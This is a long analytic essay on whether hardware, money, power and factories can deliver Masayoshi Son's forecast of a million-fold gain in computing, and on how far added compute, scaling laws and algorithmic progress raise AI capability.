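TSMC's SRAM cell took up 0.021 square micrometres on both its 5-nanometre process and the main version of its 3-nanometre process, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022). The cell is the same size on the 2-nanometre process, but better design fits 10% more SRAM into the same area, according to TSMC's *Memory*. (Tom's Hardware gives 0.0175 for the cell, but TSMC's own figure is more reliable.) A roadmap in *DTCO of NOR-Type IGZO FeFETs for 3D Heterogeneous AI Memories* (2026) shows the cell shrinking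 to 0.016 two process generations later.

An SRAM cell shrunk a million-fold would cover about a seventh of the area one atom takes up on a silicon surface. Designers can stack SRAM chips on top of a processor, but as with DRAM, they have to pay for each extra layer.

### How much a fibre can carry

In 1948 the American mathematician Claude Shannon proved that a noisy link has a maximum capacity:

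C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the range of frequencies in hertz, and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. Better equipment can approach this capacity but not exceed it.

If the signal in a fibre is a hundred times as strong as the noise, the formula gives 6.7 bits per second for each hertz. A standard amplifier works over roughly 5 terahertz, and light has two polarizations, so the fibre can carry about 67 terabits per second. This is close to what the best commercial systems achieved in 2016.

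Increasing the signal power in a fibre adds little capacity, because capacity depends on the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio. Doubling the power adds only about 15% to capacity. A ten-fold increase in capacity would take about 10^18 times as much power, which would destroy the fibre.

Long before that, the fibre distorts its own signal. Strong light slightly changes how fast light travels through the glass, so the different colours disturb one another. This distortion acts like extra noise and grows with the cube of the power P:

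S/N = P / (N + ηP³)

N is the noise from the amplifiers, and η depends on the fibre and its length. S/N is highest when the distortion is half as strong as the amplifier noise. Raising the power beyond that point reduces the capacity.

Engineers can still send more colours of light through each fibre. Standard fibre carries light well across a band about 60 terahertz wide, which at the same signal-to-noise ratio gives about 800 terabits per second. Current commercial systems carry about 100, so the data rate of a single core could grow roughly eight-fold. The Japanese laboratory record of 450 terabits per second is already more than half of that limit, though it was achieved only over a short distance.

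Parallel fibres and cores avoid this limit. A cable would need about 125,000 fibres, each carrying 800 terabits per second, to carry a million times as much as today's best commercial fibre. A coated fibre is about a quarter of a millimetre wide, so the bundle would be about 10 centimetres thick. A million-fold increase in capacity between two places is therefore physically possible, but each fibre needs its own lasers, receivers and amplifiers.

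Energy is a tighter limit for the links between chips. Moving a bit off a chip takes 1 to 10 picojoules, according to Ho and colleagues. A Blackwell chip's links carry 14.4 terabits per second, so links a million times as fast would use 14 to 144 megawatts per chip at today's energy per bit.

### The speed of light as a floor on latency

Light travels through a fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each kilometre takes 5 microseconds. In a data centre, a signal takes 1 microsecond to travel 100 metres and back. A chip running at 2 gigahertz goes through 2,000 clock cycles in that time.

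New York and Los Angeles are about 3,900 kilometres apart. Light would take 39 milliseconds to make the round trip through a perfectly straight glass fibre, and real cables are longer. Data centres in the two cities can therefore exchange a message and a reply at most about 25 times a second, whatever the bandwidth. In a vacuum, the round trip would still take 26 milliseconds. Hollow fibres, which carry light through air, come close to that speed and could reduce the delay by about a third.

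The same limit applies inside a chip. At the H100's clock speed of 1.83 gigahertz, light in a vacuum travels 16 centimetres per tick. If the clock ran a million times faster, light would travel only 160 nanometres per tick, less than twice the average spacing of the H100's transistors. Almost all of a million-fold gain would have to come from doing more operations in parallel.

### Three-dimensional chips and optical links

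Many past predictions of limits were wrong. Etiemble quotes a former chairman of the industry's technology roadmap, who said that the right improvements had always disproved such predictions, but that it would be a mistake to think fundamental limits don't exist. Ho and colleagues mention a 2005 estimate that the technology of the time could do at most about 10 billion 64-bit FLOP per joule. The supercomputer El Capitan, which uses newer technology, does 59 billion, though the estimate may have been right for the technology of 2005.

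Three-dimensional chips are the most developed alternative. They bring memory closer to the arithmetic, which saves much more energy than improving the arithmetic itself. In Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching a 16-bit number from DRAM takes about 80 picojoules, more than 500 times as much as one 16-bit operation. For processors, *Opportunities and Challenges at the Edge of Scaling* predicts that manufacturers will stack the two types of transistor in a logic circuit on top of each other. This can at most double the density unless they add more layers.

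Heat makes it much harder to stack processors than memory. Most memory cells are idle at any moment, but ten processor layers at full power would give off ten times the heat of one through nearly the same surface. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026) lists heat, power delivery and manufacturing faults among the main obstacles, and suggests new materials that spread heat within the stack.

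Optical links are already on sale. According to Hashrate Index's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 specs breakdown*, Nvidia's Spectrum-6 network switch, which has optical parts in the same package as its chip, carries 102.4 terabits per second with five times the power efficiency of earlier models. Chen and colleagues write that the bandwidth and latency of optical links hardly depend on distance. That is reasonable for bandwidth over the length of a data centre, but it holds for latency only over short distances, where the equipment causes most of the delay.

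### Computing inside memory and with analogue circuits

An analogue circuit can multiply numbers where it stores them. It stores each weight of a neural network as the conductance of a tiny component and represents each input as a voltage. The current through a component equals the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. A grid of components can therefore multiply a table of weights by a list of inputs in a single step, without fetching the weights from memory.

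But the stored values drift over time, and electrical noise adds errors to every result. Neural networks tolerate small errors better than most programs do, so the approach may still suit AI. The circuit also has to convert numbers between digital and analogue form, which takes energy and space. Chen and colleagues say computing inside memory, including digital versions, has the best energy efficiency available today, but they call scaling it to larger models a significant challenge.

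*Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) argues that GPUs and similar chips are still the better choice for training large models. It sets a goal of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for new kinds of hardware (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Rubin's 4-bit operations already take about 70 femtojoules, so reaching 1 femtojoule would be a 70-fold gain.

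### Reversible and quantum computing

Landauer's bound applies only when a circuit loses information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four pairs of inputs, so a 0 doesn't reveal what the inputs were. A reversible circuit keeps enough information to work backwards from its outputs to its inputs. It also charges and discharges its wires gradually and recovers most of the energy. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) describes reversible computing as the only way around Landauer's bound, with no known lower limit on the energy it uses.

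The main drawback of reversible computing is speed. A circuit loses less energy the more slowly it charges its wires, so a reversible chip would need many more circuits to do the same amount of work per second. Ho and colleagues left this approach out of their estimate because designers would have to rework the hardware substantially. Reversible computing could in principle allow more than a million-fold gain in efficiency, but it is still a research project.

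Quantum computers are fast only at certain problems. Etiemble explains that they could factor large numbers exponentially faster than any known method on an ordinary computer, but would be only slightly better at tasks such as playing chess or scheduling flights. He expects them to serve as add-ons to ordinary computers. Chen and colleagues also propose using the two together for some problems in optimisation, simulation and learning. Most of today's AI computing consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, for which nobody has shown a practical quantum advantage.

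Quantum computers don't escape Landauer's bound, either. Their individual steps are nearly reversible, but they also have to reset their quantum bits, measure the results and correct errors. *Bits per Joule*, a summary of Takahashi and Hayashi's *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), concludes that the bound still applies once one counts these operations.

### What researchers hope to achieve by 2035

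Chen and colleagues, who include researchers at Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and SK Hynix, call for AI training and inference to become 1,000 times more efficient in ten years, which means doubling every year. They present this target as a definition of success rather than a prediction, and the gain would come from better models and software as well as better hardware. The million-fold forecast needs only a hundred-fold gain per decade.

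If chips keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, they will contribute about 29-fold over the decade. Models and software would have to supply another 35-fold to reach a thousand-fold gain. Chen and colleagues don't expect hardware alone to be enough, and propose smaller models, numbers stored in fewer bits, and algorithms that move less data.

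## Can money, power and factories keep up?

The world could afford a million-fold rise in AI's total computing power over thirty years, but not over ten. If chips keep improving at their recent rate, yearly spending on them would have to rise about six-fold over thirty years. To get the same gain in ten years, it would have to rise 18,500-fold, to about 37 times the world's yearly economic output. Over the next few years, shortages of memory, chip packaging and electricity are likely to limit growth before money does.

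### How bigger markets pay for costlier factories

Designing a chip and building a factory for it cost about the same whether the maker sells a thousand chips or a hundred million. Each new generation costs more to develop but fits more transistors on each silicon wafer, so the maker can sell a better chip for a similar price. People find new uses for better chips, sales grow, and the added revenue pays for the next generation.

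Rock's law, which Moore credited to the Intel board member Arthur Rock, is the rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years (Conversable Economist, 2025). At that rate, a factory would become 181 times as expensive over thirty years. Moore's law would put 33,000 times as many transistors on each chip over the same period, so each transistor would still become about 180 times cheaper if the factory made the same number of chips.

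| What | When | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Factory, 5-nanometre process, 20,000 wafers a month | planned in 2020 | $12 billion |
| Factory, 2-nanometre process, 20,000 wafers a month | 2026 | $25–35 billion |
| Standard EUV lithography machine | in use since 2019 | about $180 million |
| High-NA EUV machine | now shipping for research | $380–400 million |
| Hyper-NA EUV machine | in development | perhaps $1 billion |

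The first row is from Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Commits to $40 Billion Investment of Arizona Fab*, and the range in the second is from TechSpot. The cost of a factory with the same output rose two- to three-fold in six years, close to the 2.8-fold rise expected under Rock's law. Spread over five years of production, the factory's cost per wafer rose from $10,000 to at least $21,000. Inflation accounts for part of that, but a wafer would need to hold about twice as many transistors to keep the factory's cost per transistor level. SRAM density increased by only about 10% from the 5-nanometre to the 2-nanometre process.

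Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, account for about a fifth of a factory's cost, according to Quartz (2026). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which the most advanced chips require. The high-NA version prints finer details but covers only half the area at a time, so a large AI chip needs two exposures that line up exactly. TSMC plans to do without high-NA machines until at least 2029, and LaPedus, in *Foundryecosystem Report*, lists the price among the likely reasons.

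Chip sales have grown much more slowly than factory costs. They reached $298.55 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up 79% from a year earlier, but four such quarters would total only about eight times the sales of 1995. Chip makers coped by sharing factories. Nvidia, Apple and AMD all rely on TSMC, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced processors. People have predicted for decades that factory costs would end Moore's law, and sharing is one reason they were wrong. But with only three companies left, sharing can't go much further. If Rock's law held for another thirty years, a $25 billion factory would cost $4.5 trillion, roughly Japan's yearly output.

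Research has become more expensive too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated how many researchers chip companies could employ by dividing the companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. This number rose about 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, while transistor density kept growing at about the same rate, so by 2014 each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If this trend continues, keeping Moore's law going for another thirty years would take seven or eight times as many researchers as now. AI might do some of this work. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* describes using AI to bring new machines to market sooner, though the company's research spending still rose 9% that year.

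### The memory shortage of 2026

The average price of DRAM rose about 4.5-fold in a year. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 369% from a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%, according to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year*. Manufacturers had moved their best production lines to HBM and server memory, which left less for other buyers. Estimates by the research firm TrendForce, reported in Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026), imply that ordinary DRAM prices more than doubled in two quarters.

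Memory was already the most expensive part of an AI chip before these increases. Epoch AI estimated the cost of each component and multiplied it by the number of chips made:

| Component | Share of cost, early 2024 | Share of cost, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Processor dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other | 15% | 10% |

Total spending on components grew from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for two thirds of the increase. With worst-case errors in every estimate, memory's share of spending in late 2025 could be anywhere from 54% to 73%. The processor dies that TSMC makes (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) account for only about 13% of the cost of components.

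Memory and packaging limited AI chip production in 2025 more than the supply of processor dies did. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the four largest AI chip designers used about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, a method of mounting processors and memory side by side in one package. They used only 12% of advanced processor dies. In principle, they could have bought eight times as many dies by outbidding makers of phones and computers, but only about a ninth more memory and packaging.

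This changed when AI chips moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Apple and others also use. By May 2026, capacity on that process was scarce too. LaPedus cites a TrendForce forecast that the packaging shortage will ease slightly by 2027, when TSMC plans to have over 60% more capacity.

Memory may stay scarce for longer. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise every quarter until mid-2027 and then level off or keep rising slowly, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together, its forecasts imply that prices will be 8% to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than a year earlier. Han (2026), in *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%*, reports that unnamed industry sources expect supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50% for two to three quarters. If that happened, prices would probably rise more than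 TrendForce forecasts.

Because of these prices, spending has become a poor guide to how much computing power companies are adding. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar; DRAM and NAND Flash to Account for 68%* (2026) forecasts that large cloud companies will raise their capital spending by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with memory taking 47% of the total in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. After paying for memory, they would have $105 left in 2026 and $95 in 2027 for processors, buildings and everything else. All the growth in 2027 would go to memory, and much of it would pay for higher prices.

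### Electricity and local opposition

A company can build a data centre that draws a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, in roughly two years, according to Epoch AI. Connecting it to the grid can take longer. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years to build in rich countries, and that about a fifth of planned data-centre projects risked delays because of the grid. Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power from gas on site, but they then have to find turbines and a gas supply.

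Residents also oppose new data centres, mainly over electricity bills, water use and noise. By March 2025, opponents had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes. Developers can often build elsewhere, so opposition probably slows the growth of computing power more than it limits the eventual total. But only a limited number of places have spare power, willing neighbours and good network links.

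Data centres of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, according to the same agency. It projected that they would use 945 terawatt-hours in 2030. That is an average of 108 gigawatts, which is difficult to supply in a few regions but small for the world as a whole.

### The Bank of England's warning about AI borrowing

Large technology companies used to pay for most of their data centres out of profits, but they now borrow heavily as well. In its November 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of debt that year. Milliken and Seers report in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* that these companies, together with chip makers and data-centre companies, were borrowing more than most governments. The cloud companies'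 bond sales had more than doubled in a year and made up about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*.

The Bank called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". It is circular when, for example, a chip maker guarantees the debts of a customer that borrows to buy its chips. If the customer fails, the chip maker loses both a buyer and the money it guaranteed. Cloud companies also make long-term promises to rent data centres that other firms borrow to build, and these promises don't appear as debt on the cloud companies' balance sheets. The Bank put the cloud companies' total obligations, including such commitments, at over $4 trillion. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) adds that some private lenders have become choosier about which projects they fund.

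In July, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence that AI companies were making it harder for others to borrow. By November, the Bank thought AI borrowing could push up interest rates worldwide. Share prices had fallen 4% to 6% over three months on worries about AI, but the Bank had found little effect on other markets so far and did not predict a crash.

A crash could still hold back growth for years. Transatlantic cable capacity stagnated for about fifteen years after the dot-com boom, although the fibres laid during it remained useful. AI chips lose most of their value within several years, so an AI crash would leave less useful equipment behind.

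### Son's forecast for 2040

In July 2026 Son predicted that AI would need $5 trillion of investment a year by 2040. The money would go to data centres, chip production, energy systems and other infrastructure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *SoftBank Group’s CEO says US$5 trillion a year needed globally* (2026). He also predicted that AI data centres would need 3 terawatts of power, at first mostly from gas and later from nuclear fusion, and that AI revenue would reach 20% of world output. He did not explain how he arrived at the $5 trillion or the 20%, according to AsiaOne's *SoftBank's Son says AI will need $6.4t per year by 2040* (2026).

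This is a very different argument from the one he made in 2010, when he expected better chips to deliver the gains at no extra cost to the customer. He predicted that a 30,000-yen handset in 2040 would hold a million times as much data. He now expects AI to grow through enormous spending, which is closer to how it has grown since 2020.

Son defended the cost by comparing it with the revenue he expects. wallstreet-online's *SoftBank-Chef Son* reports that he put AI's yearly revenue in 2040 at about $46 trillion and its profit at about $23 trillion. If $46 trillion is 20% of world output, total output would be $230 trillion, compared with about $120 trillion today. Reaching that would take growth of less than 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, which is unremarkable. Investment of $5 trillion a year would then be 2% of world output and 11% of AI revenue, which is easily affordable if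 AI earns that much. Stanciuc (2026), in *Masayoshi Son says AI will cost $5tn a year by 2040*, rightly objects that Son assumes the revenue he needs to justify.

The 20% figure also mixes two measures. World output counts only the value that each company adds, while revenue counts everything it sells. If a business pays an AI company, which pays a cloud company, which buys chips from Nvidia, the same dollar can appear in revenue three times. AI revenue equal to 20% of world output would therefore represent less than 20% of the economy.

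Son's data centres would use 3 terawatts, slightly less than the 3.5 terawatts of electricity the world now generates on average (about 31,000 terawatt-hours a year). AsiaOne's figure of 1.8 times the world's current power consumption is therefore too high. But 3 terawatts is about 28 times what the International Energy Agency projects for all data centres in 2030, and reaching it from that level in ten years would take growth of 39% a year.

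Son's money and power figures are also hard to reconcile, because $5 trillion a year won't pay for 3 terawatts of data centres by 2040 unless they become much cheaper per gigawatt. Even if companies invested that much every year from 2027 to 2040, the total would be $70 trillion, or $23 billion per gigawatt. By Nvidia's specifications, a gigawatt data centre holds about 400,000 Rubin chips. At $37,000 each, the price of a Blackwell chip, they would cost $15 billion. The remaining $8 billion would have to cover the buildings, networks, power stations and chip factories, as well as replacements for chips that wear out or become obsolete.

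### What a million-fold increase would cost

If price-performance grows by a fraction g a year, buying a million times as much computing power after T years requires

growth in yearly spending = 1,000,000 / (1 + g)^T

If price-performance improves by 49% a year, a million-fold increase over thirty years requires spending to grow only 6.4-fold. Achieving the same increase in ten years would require spending to grow 18,500-fold, or 2.7-fold every year, because price-performance would improve only 54-fold in that time.

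At the end of 2025, companies were spending about $240 billion a year on AI chips. The table shows what they would have to spend in the final year, in 2025 dollars, at three rates of improvement. The two lower rates are the bottom of Epoch AI's range and Coyle and Hampton's rate for GPUs.

| Growth in price-performance | Yearly spending after thirty years | Yearly spending after ten years |
|---|---|---|
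| 49% a year | $1.5 trillion (6.4 times) | $4,450 trillion (18,500 times) |
| 36% a year | $24 trillion (99 times) | $11,000 trillion (46,000 times) |
| 21% a year | $790 trillion (3,300 times) | $36,000 trillion (149,000 times) |

A million-fold gain in ten years is impossible at any of these rates. Even at 49% a year, spending would pass Son's $5 trillion after about three years and the world's present output after a little over six. If spending on chips reached $5 trillion in ten years, computing power would grow about 1,100-fold. Even if the starting point is the $52 billion that chip designers paid for components in 2025, instead of the price their customers paid, a million-fold gain would require spending to reach $960 trillion, eight times world output.

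Whether the world could pay for a million-fold increase in thirty years depends almost entirely on how fast price-performance improves. At 49% a year, the increase would cost little more than 1% of today's world output. At 36%, it would cost about 8% of world output in 2055 if the economy grows 3% a year. That is a very large share for one kind of equipment. At 21%, no plausible economy could pay for it. Sustaining 49% for thirty years is an optimistic assumption, because the energy efficiency of present transistor technology may have room to improve only about 200-fold. The figures also leave out electricity and buildings, which become a larger part of the cost as chips get cheaper.

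### Whether the build-out will continue past 2030

Epoch AI expects present trends in AI computing to continue through 2030, and the projects under way support that forecast for at least the next few years. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona from $12 billion to $265 billion, but it hasn't said when it will build the latest factories, because that depends on demand.

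The supply of lithography machines may slow growth around the end of the decade. ASML sold 48 EUV machines in 2025, only four more than in 2024. In late 2024 it forecast revenue of €44 billion to €60 billion for 2030, or growth of 6% to 13% a year from 2025. AI chip production can grow faster than that for a while by taking factory space from phone and computer chips. But if the largest AI chip designers used 12% of advanced dies in 2025 and their use grew 1.7-fold a year, about as fast as spending on chips has grown since 2024, they would need all of them by about 2029. ASML may well exceed its 2030 forecast, since that forecast predates the latest surge in orders.

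Whether lenders keep lending depends mostly on how much customers will pay for AI. If revenue grows as quickly as Son expects, the debts are manageable, and electricity and factories limit growth instead. If revenue grows more slowly, lenders could stop funding new data centres long before the grid reaches capacity.

A slowdown in chip improvement matters more to the thirty-year forecast than a financial crash. If spending on AI chips stayed at its 2025 level and their performance per dollar grew 49% a year, computing power in 2055 would fall short of the million-fold gain by a factor of 6.4. If performance per dollar grew 21% a year, it would fall short by a factor of about 3,300.

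## Does more hardware make AI more capable?

More hardware makes AI more capable, but by most measures the gain is much smaller than the increase in hardware. Better algorithms have contributed about as much to recent progress as extra computing has, and better chips alone account for only about an eighth of that progress. Son's stronger claim, that machines will become "a million times smarter", doesn't follow from a million-fold increase in hardware.

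### Transistors and brain cells

Son expected a chip to overtake the brain once it had more than 30 billion transistors, one for each brain cell. In SoftBank's written version of the 2010 talk, he argues that a synapse, the junction where one brain cell signals another, is either on or off, like a transistor.

A brain cell, or neuron, does much more than a transistor. It receives signals from thousands of other neurons through synapses, some of which make it more likely to fire and others less. It combines these inputs over a few thousandths of a second and, if the total passes a threshold, sends a brief electrical pulse to thousands of other neurons. The pulse is roughly on or off, but each synapse can have many possible strengths, and changes in those strengths are a large part of how the brain learns.

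A transistor only switches a current. Storing the strength of one synapse as a 16-bit number in SRAM takes 96 transistors, and doing arithmetic with it takes more. But transistors can switch about 2 billion times a second, while an average neuron fires about once a second or less. Counting transistors and neurons therefore can't show whether a chip or a brain is more powerful. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a 2022 graphics card that most buyers wanted for playing games, has 76 billion transistors, far more than Son's threshold.

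A better comparison counts operations. Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, did this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods was

FLOP/s = synapses × pulses per synapse per second × FLOP per pulse

The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If each receives 0.1 to 1 pulses per second, and imitating its response to a pulse takes 1 to 100 FLOP, then imitating all of them takes between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s. After comparing several methods, Carlsmith thought that 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%.

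One Blackwell chip, at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s, already exceeds Carlsmith's middle figure. But storing the brain's synapses at two bytes each would take 200 to 2,000 terabytes, roughly the memory of 1,000 to 10,000 B200s.

Training runs have also used more computation than a brain does in thirty years. At Carlsmith's middle figure of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain does about 10^24 FLOP in that time, and Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much. If that figure is right, a shortage of arithmetic can't be the main reason AI still does worse than people at some tasks. But his first method's estimates span a factor of 10,000, which is twenty years of growth at the million-fold rate, so the comparison can't support a precise date for overtaking the brain.

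### Sutton's "bitter lesson"

The best-known argument for the importance of computing power is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton observed that, over seventy years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, but simpler methods that could use more computation later did better. The computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on searching huge numbers of positions rather than imitating how masters understand the game. The same pattern occurred in Go, speech recognition and image recognition. Sutton concluded that researchers should concentrate on search and learning, since both keep improving as computation gets cheaper.

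The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the successful methods also contain much human ingenuity. Image-recognition networks, for example, worked well because their designers built in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in a picture.

Sutton's examples are good evidence that methods which can use more hardware eventually outperform those that can't. They are weaker evidence for Son's premise, because someone had to invent each method first.

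### The scaling laws

Scaling laws put numbers on Sutton's argument. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.0 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.5 to 61%. The usual formula is

loss = E + (C₀ / C)^α

C is the training compute, and C₀ and α are constants fitted to experimental data. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable.

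Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found an exponent α of about 0.05. They saw no sign of the loss levelling off, so they set E to zero. With these values, ten times the compute reduces the loss by only 11%. A million times the compute halves it (1,000,000^0.05 ≈ 2.0), and halving it again takes another million-fold increase.

Later estimates of the exponent are higher, partly because researchers now subtract E first. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an exponent of 0.093 and reports 0.154 for the experiments behind the 2022 "Chinchilla" rule. The table shows how many times smaller the removable part of the loss becomes.

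| Increase in compute | Exponent 0.05 | Exponent 0.093 | Exponent 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 2.0 | 3.6 | 8.4 |

The Chinchilla rule comes from *Training compute-optimal large language models* (2022), by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues. Training compute is roughly

C = 6 × weights × training tokens

so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow equally. They showed this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, which beat one four times its size after training on more than four times as much text for about the same compute.

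### Limits on training data

Under the Chinchilla rule, a million times the compute calls for a thousand times the weights and a thousand times the text. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so a model trained with a million times as much compute would need about 15.6 quadrillion. That is about fifty times the usable public text people have written, which *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

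Developers can stretch the supply of text by repeating it. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues found in *Scaling data-constrained language models* (2023) that a model learns almost as much from seeing the same text four times as from four times as much new text. Even so, the million-fold run would still be short of text by a factor of thirteen. Choosing better text also helps. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which one carefully filtered collection made training ten times as efficient, although most older web collections were within a factor of three of one another. Developers also train on text written by other models, and on images and video.

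Text alone is therefore probably not enough to scale up 2022-style training a million-fold. Developers may not need to, since they now put much of their compute into other kinds of training.

### What a fall in loss means in practice

Although a million times the compute only halves the loss, small falls in loss have come with large new abilities. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives losses on a fixed test set of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and about 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began answering long-standing questions in mathematics one after another, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

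Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects more to appear as the loss falls from 0.70 to 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be. Researchers can therefore use a scaling law to forecast the loss of a much larger model reasonably well, but not what the model will be able to do.

OpenAI's figures also show that loss doesn't fall at a steady rate over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) find that it fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. OpenAI credits the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute. However, the evidence is thin because it comes from 13 models from one company and a small test set taken from its own code. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,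 the blogger Zvi adds that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the early figures.

Zvi also points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between to what happens after a model has learned to predict text.

### Reinforcement learning and computation spent on answers

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers train models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as programming tasks, and the training strengthens the behavior that led to correct answers. Reasoning models trained this way write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the same model can then give a better answer by using more computation on a question.

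The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 cover neither of these uses of hardware. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models helped as much as a ten-fold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models use much more computation for each answer. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests into one score, rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year.

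Reinforcement learning also eases the shortage of text, because the model produces its own practice material. But it works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI warns that tasks whose answers are hard to verify may not have seen the same speed-up.

### How much progress comes from better algorithms

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, an improvement of 2.8 times each year.

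Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method. They combined scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability, then assumed that

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The estimate of k comes from families of Llama models that share the same methods but differ in size. Whatever compute doesn't explain goes into b, which stands for the quality of the algorithms. The estimates are 0.168 for k and an increase in b of 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given ability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. This figure is very uncertain because the three Llama families give different values of k, and the possible range runs from no improvement to fifty-fold a year.

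The best models gained 0.55 units of ability a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms alone would have produced about 0.3 of that. The formula gives 0.27 for five-fold growth in compute, so the two add up to roughly the measured total.

### Why algorithms and hardware are hard to separate

Some algorithms help only at large scale, but this split treats algorithms and compute as independent. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing improvements from a small model one at a time and measuring how much more compute it needed. For most improvements, the compute needed less than doubled. Together, the changes since 2012 made the small model only 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading type of language network before 2017. Including estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the gain was still less than 100-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

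They then trained LSTMs and transformers, the type of network in nearly all current language models, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at one level of loss to 29-fold at a lower one. Extended to the large models of 2023, the results give this breakdown:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
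| All other changes in the breakdown | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two gains depend on scale and together account for 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. A developer using the transformer on a small computer would have missed most of its benefit. Some of the progress that simple estimates attribute to algorithms therefore came from hardware, and algorithmic progress may slow if compute stops growing.

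The experiments were small, though, with at most 29 million weights in a model. The 352-fold figure is sensitive to the exponent for LSTMs, which researchers have studied much less than transformers. The work also stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

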